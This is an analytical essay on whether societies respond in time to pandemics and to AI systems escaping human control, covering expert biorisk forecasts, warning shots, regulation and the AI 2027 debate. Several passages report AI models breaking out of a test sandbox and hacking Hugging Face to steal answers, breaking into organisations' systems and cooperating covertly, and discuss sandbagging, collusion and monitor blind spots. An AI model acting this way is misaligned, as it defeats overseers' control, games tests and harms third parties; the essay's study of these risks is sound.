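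The comparison may understate the effect of government action, because an order in one county can frighten people in the next, and everyone heard the same national warnings. Still, an assessor who had modelled only the laws would have missed most of the early response.

Vaccines took much longer, even though scientists developed them faster than the previous record of about four years, set by a mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first human trial of a vaccine began in March. Most of the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. In December, eleven months after the genome appeared, Britain gave the public the first dose of a vaccine that had completed full trials. It took roughly another year for half of the world's people to receive a first dose, and people in poor countries waited longest. The World Health Organization estimates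 that nearly 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal years.

The quick response, caution, and the slow one, a vaccine, depend on each other. Caution limits deaths until the vaccine arrives, but it saves far fewer lives if nothing better follows. In Weitz and colleagues' example, caution held deaths near 71 a day. If a vaccine reaches everyone after eleven months, at most about 24,000 people die before then, compared with 94,000 if nobody had been careful. If it takes two years, the toll could reach 52,000.

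Public caution also has limits that COVID-19 did not fully test. People stayed at home because they could see the danger in the news and because others kept hospitals, farms and power stations running. In a much deadlier pandemic, many of those workers would reasonably stay at home too unless they had good protection, and public caution could not make up for their absence.

### Expert estimates of biological risk

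AI could help someone to cause a pandemic on purpose or by accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, reports what 46 experts in biology and biosecurity thought of this risk, along with 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These are the median experts' answers:

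| Scenario | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts carry out a dangerous laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard is for developers to keep the leading models closed and make them hard to trick into helping. Another is a legal requirement that companies making synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The experts think the two together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

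If the annual risk stays constant, 1.25 percent a year adds up to about 12 percent over ten years, and 0.4 percent a year to about 4 percent. The experts gave figures only for 2028, so these ten-year totals illustrate the stakes and are not their forecast.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, and current models are far stronger. The experts' estimate for the present would therefore presumably be closer to their higher figure, 1.5 percent, than to the baseline, though they might also revise that figure after being so wrong about the date. The safeguards also depend on models being closed, but open-weight models trail by only months, and nobody can recall them once people have copies. Screening DNA orders avoids this weakness because it applies to the order itself, regardless of which model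 advised the customer.

Experience won't correct these estimates quickly. If the yearly risk were 0.3 percent, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97 percent. If it were 1.5 percent, the chance would still be 86 percent, so a decade without one would barely help us tell which estimate is right. A government that waits for proof of the higher risk before acting will probably still be waiting when an epidemic happens.

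### Who pays before anything happens?

People who are more hopeful about adaptation reply that countermeasures can start before an outbreak. Health agencies can continuously test waste water and travellers for unfamiliar infections. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows 25-fold in two weeks, so detecting it two weeks earlier would help a great deal. Governments can store masks for essential workers. Owners of schools and offices can improve ventilation and install air filters, which reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones.

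This is a strong reply. It means an assessor should focus on the time needed to install defences before an outbreak, rather than the time needed to develop a vaccine after one. Most of the technology exists, so the installation time depends mainly on money.

Spending on safeguards can look reasonable even if no epidemic ever comes. In the experts' scenario, safeguards cut the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. If an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that prevents at least 850 deaths a year on average. At $10 million per death prevented, somewhat less than American regulators often use, the safeguards are worth at least $8.5 billion a year.

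But nobody can identify those 850 people, so no company can charge them for the protection. A DNA company that screens its orders carefully pays for the staff and may lose impatient customers to a rival that doesn't, while everyone shares the benefit. A legal requirement, like the one in the experts' scenario, removes that disadvantage because it binds the rival too. cURL's maintainers have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. When they stopped accepting flaw reports in July, they promised to keep helping customers who paid for support, but none of the many companies that use cURL for free signed up.

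Governments can pay for defences that benefit everyone, but voters give them little reason to. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that each dollar the United States spent preparing for natural disasters saved about $15 in later damage, but they found that voters rewarded presidents for relief afterwards and not for preparation. Stockpiles are especially easy to neglect. The American national stockpile handed out tens of millions of high-grade masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

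Cleaner air has better prospects because it is useful every winter. An employer whose staff catch fewer colds gets some of the money back, and people notice when a ventilation system breaks. But employers have no reason to pay to prevent infections in other people's homes, so the market alone will probably provide too little clean air. A building code could require more, but if it covered only new buildings, most people would still work and study in old ones for decades. Governments that want protection sooner will have to subsidise filters for existing buildings, starting with hospitals and schools.

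## Would people respond in time to AI systems escaping human control?

When fraudsters use a new trick, banks see the losses, compare cases and change their checks, so the fraudsters have to look for another trick. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control could be much harder to learn from. If it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend, and could predict what would alarm them, it could behave well in tests and hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. It might also become far more capable within months, while legislators take years to pass a law.

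No known system can do all of this, but some have already escaped. According to *AISN #78*, an August 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet, and had removed their guardrails. Instead of solving one of the tests, the models broke out and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, though nobody had told them to. They were out of the sandbox for several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, starting as early as April.

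Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not establish that the other steps would follow. After the first failure, the harm still has to spread, and people have to fail to stop it and fail to recover from it. The escapes are good evidence for the first step and for slow detection, but they don't show that the models could have resisted a determined attempt to shut them down.

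### What must a warning event show, and to whom?

A warning event, often called a warning shot, is an incident or demonstration that falls short of catastrophe but gives people evidence of a greater danger. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that such events matter because governments find it easier to respond to a failure that has happened than to a hypothetical one.

People still have to agree on what the event means. In a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a reader quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Branwen was reacting to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which some people took as a sign of danger and others as a minor bug.

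A study cited in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that people could still disagree widely about the risk from AI after a disaster. If a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage, sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent. That multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which would take someone who started at 10 percent to about 22 percent. Both would have learned equally from the event, but only the person at 22 percent would be likely to demand drastic action. People may react more strongly to real deaths than to hypothetical ones, however.

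*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, lists the conditions an event must meet to change policy. It must come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people and make a vivid impression. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid and sudden, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and they might never find out whether a chatbot had helped design a virus. Harm from AI in military command is easier to attribute to AI, but armies have introduced the technology so gradually that there may never be one shocking moment.

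The post's examples show that a cyberattack's public impact can differ widely from its technical severity. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline never touched the controls of the American fuel pipeline, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

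The post treats a response as successful only if it restrains AI development, so only improving cyberdefence after a cyberattack counts as a failure. This standard is too strict for ordinary misuse, where better defences reduce the harm directly, but it makes more sense for an AI system that could defeat any defence people are likely to build.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks a warning shot works only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger. This seems to conflict with the requirement that the event be a surprise, but both can be met if experts explain beforehand what would count as a warning and the public doesn't expect it to happen so soon.

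Different defenders also need to learn different things. An engineer may be able to redesign the test using only a log of how the model left its sandbox, but a legislator needs to know which rule would prevent a repeat. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI with the Apollo programme. After the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could work out exactly what had gone wrong and correct it. AI developers often can't explain a model's behaviour that precisely, so they may fix the sandbox without fixing the model's tendency to break out of it.

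### Barnett's case for a strong response

Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argues against what he calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In one of the stories he criticises, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that oil spills are familiar accidents, whereas harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year would make people fear greater harm in the future.

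The assumption that people would not respond in time was more plausible when researchers imagined a small team building AI in a basement. In that scenario, which Yudkowsky described in 2011, the system becomes overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours, before outsiders know it exists. Barnett thinks this is now very unlikely. He expects AI to improve noticeably over years, while people study its failures and listen to experts. As evidence, he notes that in 2023, when AI had done little harm, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit and Congress discussed legislation.

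He estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to question a model after altering its internal settings, or to have a second model judge whether the first is lying.

Barnett worries more about hasty, badly designed rules than about having none. He recalls that a 1998 US copyright law made it illegal to break digital locks, even for people who weren't infringing anyone's copyright, and that some critics blame it for discouraging research on cryptography.

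Some of his evidence no longer holds, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A forecast for 2035 could still prove right, but an assessor who expects a political response should consider that the next government might undo it.

### Bensinger's reply: the problem may be too hard

Even if Barnett is right about how society will respond, catastrophe may not be much less likely. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Bensinger (2023) says he has no detailed theory of how governments will behave. He thinks it is extremely difficult to align artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) with human goals, and to stop everyone from deploying a dangerous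 version. A public panic might delay superintelligence by five or even 20 years, but he would still expect a catastrophe when it arrived.

An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent if society responds weakly:

| | Chance of catastrophe if a strong response is 10% likely | If a strong response is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| A strong response lowers the chance to 80% | 89% | 81% |
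| A strong response lowers the chance to 10% | 82% | 18% |

Whether Barnett's forecast is right hardly matters in the first row, but it matters more than almost anything else in the second. Evidence that people are worried therefore can't settle the argument without evidence that their response would work.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety research, objected that deployment is a social question, since it depends on regulation, competition and pressure on company leaders. Bensinger replied that he needs only weak claims about society, for example that if fifty large companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. This is easy to believe, since if each had an independent 5 percent chance of using it, the chance that at least one did would be 92 percent. With three companies, however, the chance would be only 14 percent. Governments can influence how many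 companies get that far, which supports Moskovitz's objection.

Schubert also asked how anyone can be confident of catastrophe if it depends on society's response and nobody knows what that will be. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty was one of his main reasons for hope. But he thought the necessary response was so far beyond anything governments had done that he could doubt it would happen without predicting what they would do instead. This is reasonable if only an unprecedented effort would be enough. His argument is weaker on delay, because a 20-year delay would also give researchers more time to work on alignment, and he needs a separate reason to think they would fail.

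### AI 2027 and the missing defenders

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In one, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a succession of self-improving AI systems that it wrongly believes are aligned. The American and Chinese AIs eventually strike a deal, and the resulting AI, Consensus-1, kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

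Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argued that a world with such medicine should be able to detect and filter out a new pathogen. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

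In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay and answered it point by point. He agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could defeat any particular attack, including a biological one. But he imagines that OpenBrain will have absorbed, partnered with or ruined its rivals by then. In his scenario the new medicines exist, but almost all of them come from the misaligned systems, and no independent group is left to build defences. He therefore assumes that defenders lose their independence before they can adapt, which is not quite the same as assuming that they are fixed.

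He also thinks that a rival six months behind would probably lose. How much six months matters depends on the speed of progress. If capability on some suitable scale doubles every year, the rival has 71 percent of the leader's capability, compared with less than 2 percent if it doubles every month.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on the post, thought a six-month gap would be fine because physical infrastructure takes years to build. His argument works best if the misaligned AI has to build factories before it can seize power, since defenders can use that time to build too. It works less well if the AI can win by hacking or persuasion.

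Buterin wanted countries to rely on many local defences instead of one dominant AI. Kokotajlo answered that this might prevent a sudden, total defeat but would not win a war. He argued that even if France protected its power grid, it would still face robot armies built in the United States and China. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than in *AI 2027*, and that slower AI progress would give defenders more room to respond.

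Having the technology also doesn't mean that somebody will deploy it. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Buterin is right that *AI 2027* leaves out defences that people could have, and Kokotajlo invited him to write a better scenario. It would have to include who pays for the air filters and when they are installed.

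### Concern, promises and protection in 2026

Public concern rose sharply in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, got 6.1 million. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the independent Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

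This supports Barnett's view that people would pay attention, but foresight and expert advice may not be the main reasons. Lichtenberg notes that Coxon's argument was old and that the audience had changed. Most Americans had turned against new data centres early in the year, and in one survey 77 percent were worried about higher electricity prices. He also describes availability cascades, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

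Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic suggested a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. The company had filed to go public days earlier. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution"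 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better predictions.

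Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to work on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. It is encouraging that two rivals are discussing a limit in public, but the discussion does not yet restrain either of them, since they haven't agreed on what to measure.

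Fewer of the responses reduce the risk. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring, which changed what its models could do unobserved. A government can also act quickly on a single model, but its action may not last. In June the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model soon after its release but lifted the restrictions within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

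State laws should last longer. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a similar law that starts in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies it covers, which earn over $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law that requires independent audits starting in 2028. These laws make problems easier to find, but they mostly let developers decide how safe a model has to be, and none requires the kind of detailed deception testing that Barnett forecast.

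Meanwhile, development continued, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same fortnight that Coxon resigned. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) wrote in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that the companies were going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

In November the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition makes the forecast partly a warning, in Schubert's terms. Earlier, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Assessors should conclude that time may be very short and that informed estimates can shift by more than a year at once.

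### What secrecy, concentration and speed do to the response

Secrecy delays any response. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and the company may not know what the model has done. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and announced it before OpenAI revealed whose models were responsible. California's reporting rule was already in force when Claude models broke out in April, but Anthropic couldn't report break-ins it hadn't noticed. It found them once it looked, so the delay of about three months doesn't imply clever concealment. Better logs and routine searches would have shortened the delay.

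Governments also need someone to explain what technical incidents mean. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a framework for tracking loss-of-control incidents and explaining them to policymakers. The framework could help with accidents like those of 2026, though less with a system that knows which signs monitors look for.

The response could be helped or harmed if only a few companies have the most capable AI. Fewer companies can reach an agreement more easily, and there are fewer of them to make a fatal mistake. But there are also fewer independent teams that could detect the mistake or build a defence against it. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, provided at least one had a trustworthy AI. He doubted that any of them would have one, because making AI safe would probably set a company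 back by more than three months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have so far released models of fairly similar capability, which is better than *AI 2027* assumed, but their internal models are harder to compare.

Laws would have the most trouble keeping up with sudden progress. California's law took effect a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, and compulsory audits in Illinois will begin more than five years after it. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, AI could be doing most AI research before the first compulsory audit. Companies can act faster, as OpenAI did after July, but a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. A law passed now could shorten the delay if it set out in advance which test results would require training to stop, much as stock exchanges decide in advance which price falls will halt trading.

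### Can defenders rely on their own AI?

Faster institutions would help, and defenders could also use AI to keep up with AI threats. Automated defense works well against spam because filters don't deliberately let spam through. But if the AI systems guarding against a misaligned model are also misaligned, they may deliberately do the job badly.

AI monitors can fail together even without bad intentions. Suppose a company has three monitors, each of which misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, all three miss only one dangerous action in 1,000. But if 5 percent of dangerous actions fall into a shared blind spot, all three miss at least 5 percent, or fifty times as many, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot would not lower that minimum.

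Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who commented on Buterin's essay, thinks such shared faults are likely. He argues that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Text written by one model also ends up in the training data of others, and can make them behave alike. Buying monitors from different companies therefore gives less protection than it seems.

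Lukas Finnveden, another participant, fears that several misaligned systems would deliberately cooperate against people and divide what they gained. Davidson replied that one of them might do better by exposing the others, especially if people could offer it a legally enforceable reward. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or could tell which system to believe. His second doubt is more serious, unless the informer can point to evidence people can check themselves, such as a copy of a model on a server where it shouldn't be. Cooperation between AI systems is no longer purely theoretical, since the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of 18 August reported that OpenAI's agents had cooperated covertly before the summer's cyberattacks.

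Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that holds back on defensive research. The company asks the AI for the 50 most promising defences and asks human experts for their own 50. If the experts come up with an excellent idea that the AI should have found, the company investigates and trains the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo answered that the results would rarely be so clear. People already disagree about whether AI companies neglect good safety ideas from bad motives or for ordinary reasons, and they would disagree about an AI too. He accepted that the test would be more likely to work if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences built. Training the AI to stop holding back might teach it to hide its omissions better.

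Some defences don't depend on an AI's honesty. Engineers can keep a dangerous test on machines with no physical connection to the internet, and a person can hold the only key that lets a model copy itself elsewhere. Air filters clean the air no matter which system designed the pathogen, though people would have to test the filters themselves if an AI they distrusted had designed them.
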